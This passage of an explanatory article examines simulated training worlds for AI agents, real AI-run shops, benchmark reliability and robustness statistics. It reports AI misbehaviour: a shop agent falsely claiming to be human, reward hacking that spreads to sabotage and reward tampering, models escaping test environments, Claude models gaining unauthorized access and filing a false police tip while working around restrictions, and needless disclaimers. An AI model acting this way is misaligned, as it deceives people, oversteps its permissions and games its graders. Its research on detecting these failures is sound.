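The real counterpart was Project Vend, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office that an agent called Claudius ran in 2025. Customers wrote to it on Slack. Anthropic explains that the agent kept notes on its balances and expected cash flow because the shop's full history would not fit into the model's input. Even this shop was partly simulated. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without making that clear to the agent, and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails.

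The shop lost money in its first phase, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes for almost nothing, according to The Decoder. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) adds that Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and added shops in New York and London. Anthropic reported that the business had become profitable and that weeks with negative margins had largely ended. According to Anthropic, the engineers had also changed the agent's action space by adding tools for setting reminders and for collecting payment before ordering goods, which made the agent harder to cheat. A second agent, "Seymour Cash", acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though The Decoder calls the results of this arrangement mixed. Because the models,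 tools and locations all changed, these results don't show how much the better models contributed.

Later businesses had varied results:

- Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated another vending agent into giving away all its stock, and the business went bankrupt, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls.
- Andon Market is a San Francisco gift shop run by Luna, an agent that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. It had a budget of $100,000. Luna hired two people but forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), then persuaded one of them to come in at the last minute.
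- In Stockholm, an agent called Mona took over a café. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a favourable account after two weeks, which is too short a period to show whether the café can make a lasting profit.

Andon Market lost about $13,000 early on, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg. Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Half of that would go to the rent of $7,500 a month, so even a good human manager might have struggled. In September 2026, a Slashdot headline linking to SFGate's account of a visit still described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast. Andon Labs also protected the experiment from some of its consequences by signing the lease, helping with permits and guaranteeing the employees' pay.

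These cases don't measure the sim-to-real gap for Vending-Bench, because the real shops used different models from those at the top of the ranking and had different costs, goods and human help. There is also no mention in the published accounts of any of these agents training in Vending-Bench. At most, the comparison could show whether a good simulated score predicts success in a real shop, not whether simulated practice improves an agent.

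Real shops still help show what the simulation should contain. Several of the worst losses came from people who bargained with the agent or tricked it, which polite user simulators rarely do. Andon Labs' founders told Observer that they use what they learn from the store to improve their benchmarks. Roboticists calibrate simulators in a similar way.

### Replaying a company's own records

Stock control is easier to simulate than conversation. Suppose a shop had 100 lamps last week and sold 40. If it had stocked only 30, it would have sold 30. A program can work this out from the sales record because the size of the shop's order didn't affect how many lamps customers wanted. But a customer's next message depends on what the agent has just written, so an old conversation is of little use once the agent says something new.

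In *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues turned Amazon's historical data into a simulator of this kind and trained ordering policies in it. Their best method outperformed a standard ordering rule both in simulation and in live operation. Even here, replay can understate demand. If the shop had only 40 lamps and sold them all, the record doesn't show how many more people wanted one.

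*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) also reported live results, with energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two real facilities. The agent learned from the facilities' operating data, so the result is better evidence for learning from a site's own records than for training in an invented world. In both projects, sensors or sales records measured much of what the business cared about. An office agent's employer may want tact or good judgement, which are harder to record.

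### Sales, funding and missing results

Demand for simulated workplaces has grown quickly. The research firm Sacra estimates that Fleet, which sells replicas of software such as Salesforce and Excel, reached annualized revenue of $60 million in April 2026, up from $1 million in 2025. The annualized figure is the latest quarter's revenue, about $15 million, multiplied by four. Plato raised $16 million in October 2026 from investors including Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Turing lists as customers all nine AI laboratories that it considers frontier.

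Deeptune's founder told Fortune (2026) that the training-data industry will come to focus mainly on building realistic copies of the businesses where models might work. This is a seller's forecast, made as investors warned that AI companies were running out of good human data.

The revenue, funding and customer figures don't measure how training changes an agent's work in a real firm. Laboratories presumably buy environments because they see some benefit, and they may have private results that justify the cost. But they could also be buying them to improve benchmark scores or keep up with competitors.

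Turing is well placed to test whether training in invented offices prepares an agent for real records. It could train one copy of an agent in firms like Cirrus Sleep, give a second copy an equal amount of training on simpler tool-using tasks, and compare the two on CompanyBench. A business would have to assign live work to the two agents at random and measure the results to find out whether the training also prepares an agent for real customers and colleagues.

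## Failures that simulated training causes

An agent can fail outside the simulator because its training left something out or taught it something harmful. If the delivery robot slips on a floor wetter than any it trained on, the range of perturbations was too narrow. If it takes shortcuts that only a faulty simulator would allow, it learned that habit in training, and more of the same training would strengthen it.

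A researcher can tell these cases apart by comparing the agent with a copy saved before the training, or with one trained in a corrected world. If only the agent from the flawed world fails, the training caused the failure. Some studies omit this comparison, so the cause of some well-known failures is still uncertain.

### Scoring points without doing the task

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. Anthropic recounts an old example from a boat-racing game in which players collect rewards at checkpoints along the course. An agent trained to maximize its score circled the checkpoints and never finished the race, because circling earned more.

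Errors in simulated physics create similar opportunities. A simple simulator can miss a fast collision that happens between two contact checks, so a robot arm trained to put a coin in a drawer could learn to slam the coin through the closed top instead of opening the drawer.

Randomizing friction and mass would not remove the error caused by infrequent contact checks, because every copy of the simulated world would check equally rarely. Shorter time steps would make the error harder to exploit, and testing the agent in a different physics engine might reveal it.

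Software agents can exploit faulty verifiers instead. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. If each error made the verifier reject the right response, a perfect agent would score only 52%, and an agent could score higher only by matching some of the answer key's mistakes. Such errors distort the ranking of agents in a test and reward the wrong behaviour in training.

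The τ-bench figure covers one part of one benchmark, so it is weak evidence about training worlds in general. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides better evidence. In April 2026 the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and inspected them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use, for problems ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks, and returned them to use only after repairs.

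### Whether cheating spreads to other tasks

A model that learns to cheat on coding exercises can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model hints about how to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments they knew could be exploited. According to the company's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, as soon as the model learned to cheat, it also began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with people who had bad intentions and sabotage research.

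When the researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that the model had generalized from the idea of breaking rules rather than from the coding tricks themselves. A business using the model would still get code that passes its tests without working.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute report some of the same effect outside a company's own training systems. They have published their code.

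A later Anthropic experiment found a narrower effect. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments in which earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found a way to cheat. They then tested it in simulated scenarios where another language model wrote every tool's replies. Anthropic reports that the model tried to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other simulated systems, and that it was willing to tamper with its own reward and give dangerous advice to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the same model misbehaved less in the cybersecurity scenarios, so the flawed environments caused at least part of the problem.

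But the model behaved no worse than an ordinary Claude model on tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading, according to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. For example, it refused to help a user with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to comply only by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it forms a representation of its grader and acts on what it predicts the grader will reward. Such a model might behave well in ordinary conversation but badly wherever it detects a score. The bad behavior could also appear in business use, because many companies rate their service desks on customer satisfaction or the number of closed tickets, and an agent could treat these figures as a grade.

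The two Anthropic experiments found different results on how far cheating spreads, possibly because they started from different models and used different tasks. Both also used a much larger share of exploitable environments than a normal training run does, so they show what reward hacking can cause, but not how much of it a typical model has learned.

### Learning the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correct verifier if that goal and the right one always coincide in training. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in the Procgen collection, where the coin normally lies at the far end of each level. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin. The agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Every reward in training had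 been correct, but reaching the coin had always meant reaching the end of the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why domain randomization can fail to stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. Their example is a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in 1,000, and finding it is worth 1 point. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages about 0.999 points in training, so it has almost nothing to gain from learning the right goal. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the same mouse scores close to 0.

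A theorem generalizes this to returns between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training mazes that separate the two goals, and suppose that training stops within ε of the best possible average return. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal can count as fully trained. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Which goal a network learns also depends on which is easier to learn.

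To fix this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues choose mazes by regret, the shortfall from the best possible return. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it is elsewhere, so a teacher that maximizes regret keeps moving the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to look for it. They prove that a policy within ε of the minimax-regret solution is within ε of the best return for any mix of mazes.

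That proof assumes that the mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can be best in every maze. The delivery robot cannot see how slippery the floor is, so no single policy is best on every floor. The guarantee for the robot is therefore weaker by the amount of regret that no policy can avoid.

The researchers tested three kinds of maze and varied how often a maze separated the two goals, from 1 in 100,000 mazes to 1 in 10. The table shows roughly how large that share had to be before agents trained with domain randomization learned the right goal.

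| Usual training maze | Wrong goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Few keys, many locked chests | Collect more keys than needed | 10% |

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough, so no single share is safe for every world.

Choosing levels by regret usually worked with fewer of these mazes. In the corner mazes, every regret-based method taught the right goal at a share of 1%. The best method combined ACCEL, which edits the levels it replays, with a separate program that solved each maze to calculate the exact regret. It was robust in all three kinds of maze at every share tested above zero.

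Most real tasks have no program that can calculate the best possible return. When ACCEL estimated this from the agent's highest return so far on each level, it did worse than domain randomization in the mazes with keys. The agent rarely did well by chance in mazes with few chests, so its highest return there was far below the best possible one.

If no training maze separates the intended goal from the wrong one, replaying old mazes cannot help. ACCEL can still succeed if its edits can create such a maze, for example by moving the cheese. The designer therefore doesn't need to guess the wrong goal in advance, but the simulator has to be able to produce a world that exposes it, and the reward in that world has to be correct.

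Other kinds of robustness training could make a wrong goal more harmful by making the agent better at pursuing it. For example, a robot that has learned to deliver parcels to the wrong place will do so more reliably if it has also learned to cope with wet floors and weak motors. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite this concern about advanced AI systems.

### Robust only to familiar attacks

Simulated training can leave exploitable weaknesses even in Go, which should suit robust training because the simulator is the game itself and the verifier only has to determine who won. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes agents that defeated KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, even though human amateurs can beat these agents. In their most effective attack, KataGo's stones form a ring, and KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until the attacker can capture it.

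KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so it had little practice against an opponent with such a strange style. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained the ring attack.
- The researchers alternated between training KataGo and training an attacker, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the latest attacker.
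- They trained a new program with a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original network design was to blame.

Researchers trained new attackers against each program. A program's amount of search is the number of steps it uses to look ahead before each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo needs only 64 steps to play better than any human.

| Program | Attack | Search steps | Attacker's win rate |
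|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker, trained once more | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
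| KataGo after nine rounds | The same new attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining protected KataGo from the attacks it had practised against. The version trained on ring positions never lost to the original attacker, and after nine rounds of retraining KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers. New attacks became harder to find, and some failed when KataGo searched further ahead.

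But the program did not learn to defend against rings in general. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A human player can learn to defend against all of these variants, but each new one could defeat the program again. Attackers also took fairly little computation to train. The one that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computation that went into the program it defeated.

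The training world may have caused the original weakness. The transformer program also lost to ring attacks, so the older network design cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because the program faces only an opponent with its own strength and blind spots. This explanation is untested, since they did not train an otherwise identical program against more varied opponents. The losses after retraining show a different problem, that perturbation did not fix a weakness the program already had.

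Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks. Finding these attacks takes most of the computation, since the attackers in the nine-round experiment used 18 times as much as the defence. Other options are to train a population of different players or to keep updating the program while opponents look for weaknesses.

### Mistaking the real world for a test

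A simulated world resets after every run, so an agent may learn that damage there has no lasting consequences. This would be dangerous if the agent later mistook a real system for a simulated one.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, with minimal impact. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the company attributes most of these actions to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task.

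The published accounts do not directly attribute any case to a model confusing reality with a test, which is different from persistence. Two cases in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* come close. One model submitted a real government form after a practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Another sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, apparently while producing example content for an exercise. Neither account establishes that the model believed the website was simulated.

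Confusion seemed a better explanation for four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The models' instructions wrongly stated that they had no internet access. In July 2026, Anthropic described three of the incidents and wrote that the models appeared to have done this because they believed the systems were part of a simulation.

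The company withdrew that explanation in September. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. In one case, the model's behaviour barely changed as researchers strengthened the evidence, until they made the evidence unambiguous. In another, the model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that it would behave well if it knew the situation was real.

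The role of simulated training in this biased reasoning is also unclear. Anthropic found examples of it in training runs, but they did not become more common as training continued, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, but adding training environments designed to improve alignment made the biased reasoning less common.

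Some remedies change the test. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to isolate test environments from the internet by default and to check that each task can be solved. It also asks them to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, because a claim can turn out to be false and the model may then doubt whatever else it was told.

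### Whether better verifiers and more varied worlds are enough

Someone who builds training worlds might reply that all these failures come from poor construction and would disappear if verifiers were accurate and the worlds were varied enough.

The reply works best for reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a test by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while models from several other developers cheated 10% of the time or more. The comparison shows that frequent cheating is avoidable, but not how much of the difference is due to better verifiers.

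Even the lowest rate, 0.8%, could cause trouble in regular use. At that rate, an agent with 100 independent chances to cheat each day would cheat at least once on about 55% of days.

Verifiers are also hard to improve quickly enough, and a more elaborate verifier can give the agent more to exploit. By early 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A reward meant to encourage honesty led one model to add too many disclaimers. The model also began writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that never mentioned one, and Anthropic discarded three days of its training.

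In CoinRun, a better verifier would not have helped, because the rewards were already correct. More variety would have helped only if it included the coin's position. If the coin had stayed at the end of every level, new layouts would have made it no easier to distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end.

Go is the strongest counterexample to the reply. Go has a perfect verifier, and nine rounds of new attackers made the training more varied, but the program still lost to the next attack. But all nine attackers used some form of ring, so the experiment does not rule out that training against a much wider range of opponents would work.

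An agent may also mistake reality for a test. If every training world is simulated, an agent that assumes it is in a simulation is always right during training, and varying the simulated worlds cannot change this. Designers can instead penalize actions outside the permitted boundaries, whether or not the agent thinks the systems are real. They can also include tasks in which the correct response is to stop and report that there is no permitted solution.

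Anthropic has added a task with no permitted solution to the tests it runs before releasing a model. In a simulation of the most serious incident, Anthropic found that newer models took harmful actions much less often than the model involved, but still at a rate it considers concerning. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right this time, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do in a real system.

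## Measuring whether a trained agent is reliable

A success rate alone does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. Suppose a service desk receives ten kinds of request, all equally common, and two agents each succeed 80% of the time. Agent A always handles eight kinds correctly and always fails on the other two, while Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every request.

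| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of at least one success in five runs of a task | 80% | 99.97% |
| Chance of five successes in five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

If Agent B's runs are independent, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A business could send the two kinds of request that Agent A handles badly to a person. It can't do this with Agent B, because Agent B might approve one customer's refund and refuse another's identical request.

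Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. For Agent B it is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A task scores 0 when the agent succeeds half the time and 1 when every run ends the same way. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside mean success.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into scores between 0 and 1 for language-model agents.

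| Dimension | What it measures | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, actions and cost | Mean of (2p − 1)², for outcomes |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives a perturbation | Accuracy with it ÷ accuracy without it, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 − mean of (c − y)² |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − chance of a violation × its average severity |

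In the predictability formula, c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%.

The safety score can also hide rare damage. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in 6.4% of cases, or about one in sixteen, with an average severity of 0.6 out of 1, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its safety score is still 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96.

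Predictability combines two abilities. Calibration means the agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. Discrimination means it is more confident on the tasks it solves than on those it fails. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always claims 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which answers to check. It still scores 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84 for predictability.

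GPT-5.5 succeeded 79.5% of the time on the same benchmark and scored 0.844. An agent that claimed 79.5% confidence on every task would have scored 0.837, which is a useful baseline. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82, below its own baseline of about 0.84. A business would have learned little or nothing from either model's confidence beyond the model's average success rate.

### How the Princeton study worked

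Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. From τ-bench, they used the 26 airline tasks that remained after they excluded those with known errors. The tests were as follows:

- Each agent attempted every task five times, with the randomness in its choice of words turned off where the model allowed this.
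- GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways that imitate hurried typing, with abbreviations, fragments and small mistakes.
- A program injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls, with a probability of 20% per call.
- Another program renamed fields and changed date formats without changing their meaning.
- After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

Five runs is a small sample for measuring consistency. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has a true outcome consistency of 0.36, but it would score about 0.49 on average because five runs often happen to end the same way. An agent with a 50% chance of success would average 0.2 instead of 0.

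Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, reports a correction to the formula. An earlier version gave a task 0 unless every run had the same result, so four successes in five runs counted as no better than three. The researchers also found many runs in which an agent went straight to a website that hosted GAIA's answers. They blocked such sites and removed the answers from a file the agent could open.

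### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranged from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, but overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The table gives seven of the models' results on the airline tasks, taken from Princeton's pages on Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Google's models. "Faults" and "rewording" are robustness scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Faults | Rewording |
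|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 20.5% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 60.3% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 71.8% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 82.1% | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

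Reliability improved less on GAIA. According to Princeton's page on the model, GPT-5.5 scored 0.79 for overall reliability on GAIA but only 0.61 for consistency. The researchers found it no more reliable there than its predecessor. They suggest that open-ended web research allows more ways to fail than a service desk with a fixed list of tools.

Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a task in more ways. Most agents used similar types of action from run to run but in a different order. Calibration improved in newer models, while discrimination sometimes got worse. On GAIA, the calibration score rose from 0.63 with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the discrimination score fell from 0.77 to 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

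Comparing accuracy with overall reliability somewhat exaggerates how far reliability lags, because weak agents start with high reliability scores. Claude 3 Haiku failed most of the airline tasks, but it failed them consistently, and its accuracy was too low for perturbations to reduce it much. From that model to GPT-5.5, accuracy closed 74% of the gap to a perfect score and reliability closed 63%. The reliability scores also depend partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues designed them to be independent of it. Predictability accounts for almost two thirds of the improvement in overall reliability from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, and an agent that is always fully confident gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy.

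The low consistency and poor discrimination are therefore stronger evidence than the flat trend in the overall score. They may understate the problem, since many deployed agents choose their words with some randomness. But the study covers only two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the models to their tools on each.

### Two studies that disagree about faults and wording

In the Princeton study, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but only two did so when the request was reworded. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite with AgentRobustBench, where runtime errors lowered scores by about 30 points on average and changes in wording by less than 5.

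| | Princeton study | AgentRobustBench |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 15 commercial models | 21 models, mostly open ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters |
| Tasks | Conversations and research with many steps | One correct tool call |
| Faults | 20% of calls, with automatic retries | The first call in every task |
| Credit after a fault | For the right final result | For the right call on the next turn |
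| Rewording | The whole request, in a casual style | Typing errors or paraphrases, in the request or in a tool's description |
| Unit | Share of accuracy kept | Percentage points lost |

The difference in units explains little of the conflict. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 70.9% to 43.3% under runtime errors and to 66.0% under changes of wording. By the Princeton formula, its robustness would be 0.61 to runtime errors and 0.93 to changes of wording.

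The fault rate probably matters much more. In the code that Rabanser and colleagues print, the program injects a fault into 20% of calls and retries each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which happens on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. In a task with ten calls, the agent would see no errors in about 81% of runs, so even an agent that gave up at every error would keep about 81% of its accuracy. In AgentRobustBench, the agent faces an error in every run.

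Claude 3 Haiku's score also suggests that the Princeton test was mild. The model scored a perfect 1.00 on faults even though it solved only a fifth of the airline tasks.

Model size cannot explain the whole conflict either, because GPT-5.2 shows both patterns. In the Princeton study, it kept all its accuracy under faults and 87% under rewording. In AgentNoiseBench, it kept about 75% of its success rate under tool noise and 89% under user noise. The wording results are close, but the tool results differ greatly. AgentNoiseBench's tool noise included false and misleading replies as well as failures. An agent can repeat a call that timed out, but it may have no reason to doubt a plausible false answer.

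A long task gives an agent several chances to recover from a failed call, while AgentRobustBench allows only one. But a misread request can do more damage in a long task. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question may begin a different web search and move further from the answer with each step, whereas an agent handling an airline request has few valid actions. The results for Google's Gemini models support this only in part. Rewording hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash more on GAIA than on the airline tasks (scores of 0.69 and 0.83), but Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro each scored nearly the same on the two benchmarks.

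The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither shows whether agents in general are more sensitive to faults or to wording. They tested no models in common, so they cannot show whether larger models recover better from the same fault. To find out, researchers would have to run the same models on the same tasks and raise the share of calls with visible errors in stages from 2% to 100%.

### Testing control agents with Robust-Gymnasium

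Researchers who train simulated robots have a similar problem, since many robust methods come with their own test. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, present a shared set of more than 60 tasks, including walking robots, robot arms, dexterous hands and teams of agents. A researcher chooses a task, a part of the environment to disturb and one of four kinds of disturbance:

- Random noise can affect observations, rewards, actions or the environment.
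- An adversary can choose the most harmful disturbance to any of these within set limits.
- An internal shift changes the robot itself, for example by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5.
- An external disturbance changes the workspace, for example by adding a second robot arm that gets in the way.

The researcher decides how often the disturbance occurs and whether it is present during training. A test with the disturbance in both training and testing measures whether an algorithm can learn under those conditions, while a test that adds it only after training measures how well a finished policy handles a disturbance it has not seen. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the standard algorithm PPO lost performance quickly as the noise grew, especially when it had trained without noise.

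One of the adversaries is a language model that receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returns a false state for the agent to observe. On the four-legged Ant, it lowered PPO's performance more than uniform random noise from the same range did. Attacking every 100 steps lowered performance more than attacking every 500 steps.

Methods designed for robustness also performed poorly. OMPO, which is designed for environments that change, did much worse when gravity and wind varied or when the robot's body changed shape. In a task where the distance to a door and the height of its handle changed together, RSC learned more steadily than ATLA, which trains against false observations.

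Gu and colleagues mostly report average performance, though they mention worst-case and tail-risk scores as alternatives. A shared set of tasks makes methods easier to compare, but researchers still have to decide which disturbances a real robot is likely to meet.

### What a certificate proves

A test tries some perturbations, while a certificate is a proof about all perturbations up to a stated size. Suppose a delivery robot's network gives each route a score, and the ledge route leads by 0.6. If an error of 1 centimetre in the robot's position can change each score by at most 0.2, it can shrink the lead by at most 0.4, so the robot's choice cannot change. With an error of 2 centimetres, the lead could shrink by 0.8, so the proof fails. The choice might still stay the same, because 0.2 per centimetre is only an upper limit.

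A certificate for one action does not guarantee a good result, because the robot may reliably choose the wrong action, such as a different route when it should take the safe one. The worst-case value in a robust MDP does guarantee a minimum total return, but only for rules within the uncertainty set.

The weak point of any certificate is therefore the set of perturbations it covers, as the attacks on Pong with realistic false images showed. Language-model agents are harder to certify because there is no obvious way to measure how much a rewording changes a request. A designer can check every item on a fixed list of rewordings, but customers will write sentences that are not on it.

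### What trials without failure prove

Trials can put an upper bound on an agent's failure rate without any knowledge of how the agent works. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no trial fails, setting this chance equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. The bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

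| Trials, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

The table gives the exact limit for 10 trials because the approximation 3/n would give 30%. So a robot that succeeds in all 10 physical trials could still fail a quarter of the time. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 4.7% after 100 trials.

Testing alone cannot practically show that an agent's failure rate is very low. Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without such an error.

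The upper limit on the failure rate holds only if the trials are independent, come from the conditions in which the agent will work, and all test the same policy. If engineers retrain the agent after a failure, they have to start counting again. Repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about other tasks. Suppose an agent passed all 26 airline tasks five times each. Counting 130 trials would give a limit of 2.3%, but if each task always has the same outcome, there are only 26 independent trials and the limit is about 11%.

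### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator with the wrong friction will give the wrong failure rate however often it runs. In 2025 and 2026, roboticists began to combine the two kinds of trial with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. It works in three steps:

1. Run the policy in a large number of simulated scenes.
2. Run it in a small number of real scenes, chosen at random from the same range, and in a simulated copy of each one.
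3. Use the difference between the real results and those of their copies to correct the large simulated average.

Suppose the robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated scenes. In 50 real scenes it succeeds 38 times (76%), and in simulated copies of those scenes it succeeds 44 times (88%). The simulation overestimated the success rate by 12 points in those scenes, so the corrected estimate is 90 − 12 = 78%.

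Adding simulated trials makes the estimate more precise. The 50 real trials alone give an estimate of 76%, with a margin of error of about 12 points. If the simulator was wrong only in the six scenes where the simulated copy succeeded and the real robot failed, the combined estimate has a margin of about 9 points. Real trials alone would need about 86 scenes to reach the same precision.

The simulator has to predict which scenes are hard, but its results can be too high or too low on average, because the correction removes a constant bias. If simulated and real outcomes were unrelated, the simple correction would add noise and widen the margin to about 15 points. Researchers can avoid most of this added noise by giving the simulated results less weight when they match the real ones poorly. The estimate is then about as good as one from the real trials alone.

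A developer could use the same calculation for a service agent, with many simulated customers and a few conversations with people. Rare failures remain difficult to measure in both settings. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, 50 real trials will probably contain none, so they cannot show whether the simulator's failures match those that would happen in reality.
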